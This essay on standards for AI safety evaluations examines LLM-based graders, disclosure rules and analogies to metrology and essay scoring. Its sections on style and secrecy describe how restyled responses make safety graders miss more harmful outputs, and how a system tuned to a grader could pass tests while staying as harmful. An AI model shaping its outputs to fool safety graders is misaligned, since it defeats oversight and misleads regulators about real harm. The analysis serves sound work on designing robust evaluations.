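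*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) used two graders to rate 3,200 generated test items from 1 to 5. It names both models, explains how it averages their scores and quotes the wording for each point on the scale, but condenses the rest of the rubrics. This is enough for a reader to spot some quirks. The researchers multiply the average by 20 to report it out of 100, so the lowest possible score is 20, not 0. For audio items, the graders read transcripts and production notes, while the systems being tested hear the audio.

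Evaluators seem to rarely check automated graders against human judgment. Yang and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that fewer than 8% of language-generation papers that used a language model as a grader explicitly validated it this way. Some of the other papers may have relied on an earlier validation of the same grader, but that is weak evidence for a new test because Fiedler's results show that a grader's accuracy can vary with the subject and the system under test.

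*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from papers, leaderboards and company reports, and checked which test settings came with them. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a second laboratory would need to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those cases, the outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

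The survey may count a setting as missing when a developer published it only in an appendix, because the survey draws on many leaderboards. The basic settings also concern the system under test, so a result can pass this check without any information about the grader. Outsiders can rarely make up for missing details by comparing results, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

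### What STREAM asks about graders

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each of its 28 criteria, a developer's report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing. Three criteria apply to automated graders:

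| Topic | For half a point | For a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model | Name the base model | Also describe any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Grading process | Describe the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged responses | Also give an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and explain how the evaluator combined repeated scores |
| Validation | Say whether the evaluator compared the grader with human experts, with another grader or with neither | Also give a measure of agreement, or explain why there was no validation |

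A report can therefore earn full marks for a grader that nobody has validated. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A standards body using it for conformity assessment would have to set its own minimum accuracy for graders.

A standard would also need to be stricter than STREAM about how evaluators measure agreement. STREAM accepts a rank correlation, and its model answer reports one of about 0.8 between a grader and three microbiologists on 192 of 1,920 responses. A grader that is consistently too generous can still have a high correlation, so it would be more useful for evaluators to report how many bad answers it passed and how many good answers it failed. None of the three criteria mentions how software reads the grader's verdicts, although a more general criterion covers scoring details that could affect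 the results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detail varied even within a report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. No company fully described how it had elicited the tested model's capabilities. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues believe reporting has become more detailed over time.

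Disclosing a small detail about a test can help readers interpret its results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, and stated that the models had to choose a single answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which models must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier format had hidden. Because OpenAI had named the format, outsiders could see a likely reason for the discrepancy. A lenient grader can also hide a difference between models, but readers will have trouble working this out if the developer doesn't describe the grader.

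### A shared format for results

Evaluators also store their results in incompatible formats, which makes missing details harder to notice. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test because evaluators used different software. The paper introduces a common format that records who ran a test, which model they tested, the settings and how to interpret the score. The format also has fields for the grader model and its prompt template. For tests run with Inspect, a widely used evaluation program, a converter fills in these fields automatically if the log contains the information.

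The format requires very little, because a strict one would have excluded most existing results. But contributors often leave optional fields empty, and about 99% of the runs in the database don't identify the service that ran the tested model. A regulator could adopt the same format and make the grader fields compulsory for results that a provider submits as evidence.

An optional companion file holds each prompt, response and score. This file may be more useful to an auditor than the grader prompt, because the auditor can regrade the same responses with another grader. Regrading is also cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that a grader adds about 60% to the amount of text a test processes. With their assumptions about length and their prices for a mid-range model, grading 1,000 short answers costs about 36 cents. Grading long responses costs considerably more, but still far less than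 having experts read them.

The database's rules on corrections would suit an audit too. Contributors can't edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it. They have to add a new one and link it to the original. In an audit, this would let a reader see that an evaluator had replaced a score after changing the grader.

### How style can mislead a grader

Tuning a system to satisfy a grader makes the system safer if the rubric describes harm accurately and the grader applies it well. The danger is that graders respond to features unrelated to harm, which a developer can change without making the system safer.

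*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested how writing style affects safety graders by having a language model rewrite responses in three ordinary styles, none meant to deceive the graders. One style increased the share of harmful responses that graders missed, by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all the graders. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgments.

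An effect of this size could easily change the result of a pass/fail test. Suppose 10% of a system's responses are harmful and the grader misses a fifth of these but raises no false alarms. The grader then reports a harmful-response rate of 8%. If a change of style raises the share it misses from 20% to 44%, the reported rate falls to 5.6%. The system would now pass a test with a 6% limit, although it is as harmful as before.

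*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety graders respond to surface features, and that larger and more capable models aren't always more resistant. A carefully chosen panel of graders reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Graders that agreed more closely with people were not necessarily harder to mislead, so an evaluator who reports a high kappa on ordinary responses has shown little about how the grader would perform on a system tuned to score well with it. A standard could require a separate test in which the evaluator restyles harmful responses and reports how many more the grader misses.

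These experiments show that graders can be misled, but they don't show that any developer has exploited this weakness. They also suggest that a developer could exploit it without seeing the grader prompt, since the same general change of style affected three different graders. If a company trains its system with one grader and tests it with a similar one, the system may even drift by accident towards a style that both graders score highly.

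### When secrecy protects a test

Keeping a grader's prompt secret can't stop a provider from gaming a test it runs itself. Under the EU's code of practice, and for most high-risk systems, the provider sets up its own grader and so already knows the prompt. Competitors would gain little from reading a published prompt because their results come from their own graders. In this situation, secrecy mainly makes it easier for a provider to choose a lenient prompt without anyone noticing.

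Keeping the grader's prompt secret is more useful when an independent body applies one grader to many companies' systems. A developer with the exact prompt could generate thousands of responses, grade them privately and train its system on the grades. Without the prompt, it would have to guess at a similar one, or submit versions of its system repeatedly and learn from the scores. Limiting submissions would make the second approach harder.

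The gaming objection is stronger against a fixed-method requirement than against a disclosure requirement, because every provider has access to a compulsory grader prompt published in a standard. The standards body could reduce the risk by validating several prompts and having the assessor pick one at random after the provider has submitted its system. An assessor could also regrade a sample of responses with a second, confidential grader and investigate if the two graders' rates differ by more than usual.

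Fresh human labels offer better protection because they show how the grader performs on the system the provider may have tuned. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example knows from other systems that its grader catches 80% of harmful responses. The tuned system's reported rate is 5.6%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction raises this to 7%, still well below the true rate of 10%. Prediction-powered inference would give about 10% on average because it uses human labels of the tuned system's responses.

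### How MLCommons keeps part of its grader secret

MLCommons, a consortium that includes companies and universities, developed the AILuminate benchmark to measure how often chatbots give unsafe responses. In the first full version, described in *AILuminate* (2025), several language models judge each response and software combines their verdicts. MLCommons discloses that some of these models were trained on human labels, each decided by a majority of three people. It also publishes its grading formula but withholds the rule for combining verdicts so that developers can't use it to obtain a perfect score.

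The formula compares a system's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system. A system is "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference rate. MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which leads to many false alarms. MLCommons argues that the comparison removes much of this bias because the false alarms affect the reference system too.

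Published error rates allow an outsider to test that argument without seeing the secret rule. For the grader in its draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons reports a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. I​f these are the shares of unsafe responses that the grader passes and of safe responses that it flags, they would have the following effect on two invented systems:

| | Reference system | Tested system | Ratio |
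|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsafe responses | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Rate according to the grader | 32.4% | 40.3% | 1.2 |

A system that should get a "Poor" would get a "Good". False alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which pushes the ratio towards 1. The example combines one benchmark's error rates with another's formula, so it doesn't measure the error in any grade that MLCommons has awarded. But it shows that comparing systems with a reference won't necessarily cancel a grader's bias. With the same two error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true figures of 5% and 20%.

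Outsiders can't verify the error rates or tell whether they hold for a particular system. MLCommons publishes overall grades and separate grades for each type of hazard, but a reader would need the responses and some human labels to check them. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the grader's margin of error can span more than one grade.

Newer technology may make it easier to keep a test secret from the developer. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks, with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The test runs inside a protected computing environment so that nobody can use the questions to improve a model's later scores. An evaluator could presumably keep a grader prompt in the same environment. This would help when an independent body runs the test, but not when the provider writes the prompt.

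### Who could see what

A standard doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four options.

| Level of disclosure | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompt and configuration | Anyone can look for flaws and, with the responses, regrade them or try other wordings | Whether a developer has tuned its system to a shared grader |
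| Disclosure to an auditor or regulator | The auditor can make the same checks and ask for more evidence | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Delayed publication | Researchers can check past results after the evaluator has retired the prompt | Mistakes may emerge only after the system's release |
| Prompt withheld, accuracy published | Readers can judge whether the errors are small enough for the limit, and make rough corrections | Whether the accuracy figures are right and apply to this system |

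When a provider grades its own system, public disclosure is a reasonable default because secrecy prevents little gaming. For a shared grader, disclosing to an auditor and publishing error rates protects better against gaming. The auditor should receive the prompt, the stored responses and the grader's logs. The EU's code already allows a provider to release such material securely to the AI Office. Publishing the material later would also be useful, but the evaluator would need to archive the responses and preferably use an open-weight grader that others can still run.

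Companies may object that a grader prompt is a trade secret. A specialist testing firm has the strongest case, because the grader may be its main product. A developer's case is weaker, since a prompt for scoring responses usually reveals little about how the company built its model. Both objections apply mainly to publishing the prompt, and an auditor can examine it in confidence.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, from querying a model with minimal information about it to full access to its internal workings with comprehensive information. Companies worry that evaluators could leak secrets or carry knowledge from one client to another, and that supervising them takes staff time. The paper suggests safeguards from other industries, including confidentiality agreements,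 secure file transfers, records of who opened which document and on-site reading rooms. Auditing a grader requires less access than testing a model. An auditor who has the grader's prompt and the stored responses can regrade the responses without using the tested model, so even a company that allows only the lowest level of access could permit such an audit.

A more serious objection to publication is that the material may include hazardous content, such as the correct answer in a rubric about a pathogen. STREAM lets developers redact the dangerous parts, share them with an independent body and include that body's attestation in the report. The general instructions, the scale and the method of combining scores can usually stay public. Reed and colleagues also point out that publishing a single example question carries much less risk of contaminating later models' training data than publishing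 a whole test.

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent body did. A statement that the body received the prompt shows only that the prompt exists. If the body also regraded a random sample, had experts label the same responses, and reported the grader's false positives and false negatives, readers would know much more about the result without seeing the dangerous text.

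## How other fields choose between fixed methods and performance requirements

Like AI evaluators, laboratories that test metal or food and companies that mark exam essays have had to choose between following a prescribed method and using any method that is accurate enough. The right choice depends largely on whether the quantity exists independently of the method used to measure it. A fruit juice contains a certain amount of lead however it is tested, but the hardness of steel, as engineers usually measure it, is defined by the test.

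### Quantities that a procedure defines

In a Rockwell C hardness test, a machine presses a diamond cone into metal with a light force, then a heavier one, then the light force again. The result depends on how much deeper the heavier force drove the cone:

hardness = 100 − (extra depth in millimetres / 0.002)

In a Rockwell test, a cone that sinks an extra 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. A blunter cone or a heavier force would give a different number, and neither would be more correct. *Rockwell Hardness*, by Low, Gettings and colleagues, explains that this hardness is not a fundamental property of the material and that no other kind of measurement can check it independently. Laboratories therefore compare their machines using reference materials, such as metal blocks with an assigned hardness.

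A number like this can still support pass/fail decisions. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* calls the test satisfactory for accepting commercial shipments and says the results may correlate with strength and wear resistance. Buyers care about those properties, so the test is useful even though its procedure is partly arbitrary.

A standards body could likewise define the harmful-response rate as whatever one grader configuration reports. Laboratories could then agree on the rate, but it would be useful only if it tracked the harm the regulator wants to prevent, and the standards body would need separate evidence that it did.

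### How Codex classifies food tests

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies. In its procedural manual, the Codex Alimentarius Commission divides test methods into four types:

| Type | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: defining | The only accepted way to establish the value | Loss on drying |
| II: reference | The one method for settling disputes and calibrating other methods | Potentiometric method for halides |
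| III: alternative approved | Meets the criteria for use in inspection and regulation | Volhard or Mohr method for chlorides |
| IV: tentative | Traditional or new, but Codex has not yet determined the criteria for accepting it | Chlorine by X-ray fluorescence |

The 2023 edition of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* describes a Type I method as one whose result has no meaning apart from the method. To measure loss on drying, for example, a laboratory heats a sample under set conditions and weighs it before and after. More heat might drive off more material, so the conditions are part of what the result means. The current version, *Procedural Manual 31st Edition*, does not mention the section on methods in its list of changes.

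The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* rules out listing a Type II or III method beside a Type I method for the same food and property. Where no Type I method applies, Codex can set numerical criteria and accept any method that meets them. Its committees are supposed to consider this option before recommending a specific method. Codex also expects alternative methods to lead to the same decision about whether a food complies. At a 20% limit, Zhang's 12 grader prompts would lead to different decisions for three of the six systems.

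Codex uses Type IV for methods that lack enough validation data. Leprêtre (2026) reports a recent example, a method for measuring gamma-oryzanol in crude rice bran oil. Codex does not intend methods to stay in this category indefinitely. An AI standard could similarly list a grader configuration provisionally while laboratories collect evidence about it.

### Deriving the criteria from the limit

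Codex allows at most 0.05 mg of lead per kilogram of fruit juice. From that limit it derives what a method must be able to do: measure lead down to 0.03 mg/kg, detect it at 0.01 mg/kg, and give results whose relative standard deviation between laboratories is no more than 44%. That last figure is twice the spread that Codex would predict. For concentrations of at least 0.1 mg/kg, the prediction comes from the Horwitz equation:

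predicted relative standard deviation (%) = 2 × C^(−0.1505)

Here C is the concentration as a fraction of the total mass. At 1 mg/kg, C is one millionth and the prediction is 16%. Below 0.1 mg/kg, Codex uses a flat 22%.

The accuracy a grader needs also depends on the standard's limit on harmful responses. Suppose a grader catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful responses is 20%, the measured rate would be 21.6%, which is a small error, but if the true rate is 3%, the measured rate would be 4.9%. A standard with a low limit therefore needs a much tighter limit on false alarms.

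Chemists had many interlaboratory studies they could use to estimate how much results would vary between laboratories. AI evaluators have no comparable studies of graders, so a committee that set numerical criteria now would be guessing at what competent laboratories can achieve.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 would mean for a grader prompt

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It usually lets laboratories choose their methods, but they must validate the methods they develop and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. When only one laboratory has validated a method, Codex requires that laboratory to work under ISO/IEC 17025 or the principles of good laboratory practice.

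A grader prompt that a laboratory wrote itself would be a method in this sense, together with the model, the settings and the software that reads the verdicts. The laboratory would first define the method's scope, such as English responses to requests about cybercrime. It would then need evidence that the method works within that scope. Codex suggests four kinds of evidence for food tests, and each has a counterpart in grading:

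| Evidence for a food test | Counterpart for a grader |
|---|---|
| Regular proficiency tests | An organiser sends laboratories the same responses and checks their verdicts against hidden labels |
| Certified reference materials | The laboratory grades a shared set of responses with agreed human labels |
| Recovery studies, in which chemists add a known amount of a substance and see how much the method finds | The laboratory adds known harmful responses to a test set and counts how many the grader flags |
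| Comparison with another validated method | The laboratory regrades the responses with a second validated grader |

If the laboratory later rewords the prompt or changes the model, it would have to check whether the validation still holds. A laboratory that uses a prompt prescribed by a standard would have less to prove, but it should still show that it can get the expected results on a reference set.

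Uncertainty is harder to evaluate, because nobody can calculate from first principles how a phrase in the prompt will affect the verdicts. Hardness laboratories have a similar problem. Low (2002), in *An Empirical Approach to Determining Rockwell Hardness Measurement Uncertainty*, treats the machine and the cone as a single device and estimates that device's uncertainty from its performance. A laboratory could treat the grader's model, prompt and software the same way.

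Suppose a laboratory grades 1,000 responses and, after correcting for the grader's known errors, reports a harmful-response rate of 4%. Sampling contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.62 percentage points, variation between runs contributes 0.2, and doubt about the correction contributes 0.8. If these are independent, the laboratory can combine them:

combined uncertainty = √(0.62² + 0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.03 points

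Doubling this gives a margin of about 2.1 points at roughly the 95% level, so the laboratory couldn't confidently pass the system under a 5% limit. Grading ten times as many responses would reduce the margin only to about 1.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the correction.

### Thresholds for automated essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is the closest precedent, since software judges free text and the result can affect someone's future. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, has used scoring engines for years. In 2012, three of its researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published guidelines for high-stakes tests in which software complements human markers. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for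 Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe the thresholds that testing organisations took from it:

| Measure | Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the engine and a person | At least 0.70 | At a correlation of 0.70, the engine accounts for about half the variation in human scores |
| Loss compared with agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 | If two people reach 0.85, the engine must exceed 0.75 |
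| Difference in mean score, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the means must differ by less than 0.15 points |

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The Texas Education Agency still used this measure, along with exact agreement and the difference in means, in a 2024 study of automated scoring.

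These thresholds apply only to the results, so a company can use a simple regression or a neural network as its engine. Together they are also stricter than a single accuracy figure, because an engine that ranks essays well but scores them all too high would fail the threshold for the difference in means.

But a standards body shouldn't copy the numbers. If people label 5% of a system's responses harmful, the standard deviation of those yes/no labels is about 0.22, so a difference of 0.15 standard deviations is 3.3 percentage points. A grader that reported any rate from about 1.8% to 8.2% would meet the threshold. That threshold is far too loose for a test with a limit of 3% or 6%.

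### How ETS revised its thresholds

In its 2021 *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, ETS kept the value of 0.70 but applied it to a different measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (engine's mean squared error / variance of the true scores)

The "true score" is the average that a response would get from a very large number of trained markers. Statisticians can't observe it, but they can estimate its variance if two people mark some of the same responses. A PRMSE of 1 means the engine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the average score. Unlike kappa, PRMSE doesn't penalise an engine because individual human markers are inconsistent.

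The choice of measure can change the decision. On one exam question, Casabianca and colleagues found that the engine's kappa was 0.86 and its mean score almost matched the human mean, but its PRMSE was only 0.25.

PRMSE can also be calculated for the safety graders that Wan and colleagues tested, if the single annotator's labels count as the true scores. Always guessing the average rate gives a mean squared error of 0.044. The best grader disagreed with the annotator on 17 of 1,040 responses, which gives an error of 0.016 and a PRMSE of about 0.63. OpenAI's Moderation tool agreed with the annotator 92.3% of the time, but its PRMSE is about −0.75, well below the constant guess's PRMSE of 0. The best grader's PRMSE would be higher if some of the 17 disagreements were the annotator's mistakes.

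ETS treats 0.70 as a minimum that programmes can occasionally go below, and 0.95 as the level at which an engine can more or less replace a human marker. The right threshold between these depends on the stakes, how much of the final score comes from the engine, and what other evidence supports it. An opaque model needs closer agreement with people, because nobody can check whether it responds to the right features of the text. ETS also describes thresholds as part of a wider judgement rather than as automatic pass-or-fail rules. That suits a testing company reviewing its own engine better than a regulator, who needs to be able to tell a provider that its grader has failed.

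Casabianca and colleagues tested how much the engine's share of the score matters by adding noise to its marks for one question in an English test. With a PRMSE of 0.53, 97% of students stayed at the same performance level on the full test, where the question was worth less than 5% of the marks, but only 90% did on a shortened test, where it was worth almost 9%. In a typical safety test, the grader scores every response. Random errors partly cancel out over many responses, but consistent leniency does not, so these tests need a threshold near the top of ETS's range or a separate limit on bias.

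### Which type of quantity is a harmful-response rate?

Whether an exam answer matches a known solution, like the amount of lead in fruit juice, does not depend on the method used to check it. Experts, software and different graders can all check the answer, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A performance requirement works well here because the laboratory can measure a grader's errors against the solution.

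A harmful-response rate is closer to Rockwell hardness when people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, nobody could determine from the responses alone which of Zhang's prompts gave the right rate for copyright requests. Somebody has to choose a procedure, and that choice partly defines the rate.

But that procedure could be human labelling instead of a grader prompt. A standard could fix the rubric, the annotators' training, how many annotators see each response and how they resolve disagreements. The harmful-response rate would then be the rate that such a panel would report, and graders would be different ways of predicting it. In essay scoring, the rubric and the trained markers similarly define a good essay, and any engine that predicts the markers' scores closely enough is acceptable.

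This works only if the people agree reasonably well. ETS has found that when two markers' weighted kappa is below 0.60, the resulting engines are nearly always too inaccurate to use. When agreement is around 0.30 or lower, ETS suspects that the markers can't apply the rubric properly. A committee that got such results for copyright would need to rewrite the rubric before setting an accuracy threshold for graders. It might not have this problem with instructions for chemical weapons, so the same standard could be ready for a performance requirement in one category of harm but not another.

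### Where the analogy breaks down

The diamond cone in a hardness tester wears slowly, and a laboratory can detect the wear by testing a reference block. A laboratory can likewise detect a change in a hosted grader by regrading a fixed set of responses, but the change can happen overnight, and the laboratory may have no way to get the old grader back.

The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that as scoring engines improve, results from different years may become less comparable. When ETS upgrades an engine, it compares the new scores with both the old scores and human marks. ETS also expects the parts of an engine that analyse a response to give identical values each time they process it, which many language models can't guarantee.

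Graders' errors can also depend on the system tested, as Fiedler found with answers from two models. Similarly, fat or sugar in a food can interfere with a chemical measurement. To measure copper in infant formula, Codex prefers a method validated on infant formula to one validated on milk powder. For graders, this would mean validating on responses from the system under test, or at least from systems that write in a similar way. ETS compares average human and automated scores for each group of test takers, commonly allowing a difference of at most 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. A standard could require such a check for each system, with a tighter limit.

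Agreement between people is also a poor guide to how an automated grader will fail. ETS points out that randomly assigned markers disagree because of their individual judgement, which can't consistently favour one group of test takers. An automated grader can make the same mistake about everyone who writes in a certain way. A grader could therefore agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still favour one company's system.

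Sellers can alter a food to pass a fixed test. Codex lists the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen, as an example of a Type I method, and food laboratories have long used nitrogen to estimate protein. Before the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to diluted milk so that it would pass protein tests. About 300,000 infants fell ill. A developer that tuned its system's style to suit a compulsory grader would exploit a fixed method in much the same way.

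### The case for a fixed method

A fixed method is most attractive where no independent truth exists. If experts can't agree whether a response is harmful, an accuracy threshold doesn't resolve the dispute, because they would also disagree about the labels used to measure accuracy, and a provider could choose annotators who share its view. A fixed grader configuration gives everyone the same answer at little cost. It also makes the limit meaningful, because the committee can set it using the same configuration that laboratories will later use.

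A fixed method also prevents evaluators from trying several graders and choosing a lenient one, which a performance requirement may not prevent. Suppose a standard requires a grader to catch at least 80% of harmful responses, and a laboratory tests this on 50 of them. A grader that really catches only 70% has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. If a provider tries ten such graders, each on a fresh set of 50 responses, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%. The provider can then report only a passing test.

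A performance requirement could guard against this by having an independent body hold the labelled responses, limiting the number of attempts, and requiring the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80%. ETS advises all parties to agree on thresholds before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose one that suits them. Even then, a provider could pick the most lenient of the graders that honestly qualify. A narrow limit on bias would reduce the benefit of doing so, but only a fixed method removes the choice.

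A committee that wanted a fixed method would still have to agree on one, which can be difficult even when the subject seems routine. The National Law Review's *CODEX ALIMENTARIUS* (2025) reports "intense discussions" at Codex about how to measure moisture in whey powder.

### The case for a performance requirement

The main argument against a fixed method is that it can remain in force after it stops being useful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes an example in the Federal Register (2026). In 1972, the FDA adopted a policy of using the latest methods published by AOAC, an association that validates laboratory tests, when no regulation prescribed a method. In 1982, the US government changed its rules so that a regulation could refer only to a specific edition of a publication. The FDA's regulation then named the 1980 edition of AOAC's manual, with its supplements, until the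 FDA revoked the regulation in March 2026.

The freeze did limited damage because the FDA already chose its methods in other ways, so revoking the rule didn't change its practice. A provider whose legal compliance depended on a prescribed prompt would be less free to ignore it. Graders also become outdated much faster than chemical tests. Codex reviews its methods every ten years, but few commercial language models stay available that long, so a standard would need a new validated configuration much more often.

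If a standard fixed the grader's prompt, a mistake in it could also remain until the next revision, because a laboratory with a better grader would violate the standard by using it. Under a performance requirement, the laboratory could switch as soon as it had validated the new grader.

Some commenters on the FDA's plan worried that they would no longer know which methods the agency would use, or that it might use unvalidated ones. The FDA replied that its laboratories must validate their methods and that it publishes many of them in documents it can update more easily than a regulation. It also rejected a proposal to keep the rule and refer to the newest AOAC manual, because that would still exclude methods that might be more suitable.

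Codex avoids a gap when it replaces a Type I method by setting a date for the change. The replacement can be a set of Type II and III methods if the quantity no longer needs to be defined by a procedure. An AI standard could schedule replacements in the same way by keeping the grader configuration in a separate document with a version number and an expiry date. In Europe, the Commission would probably have to review each new version before that version could give a presumption of conformity, which would slow updates.

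The FDA's experience supports giving regulators flexibility in choosing methods more strongly than it supports giving AI providers the same flexibility. The FDA's rule applied to its own enforcement laboratories, which gain nothing by passing contaminated food. A provider that assesses its own system benefits from a lenient grader, so it should have to give more evidence for its choice of method than the FDA does.
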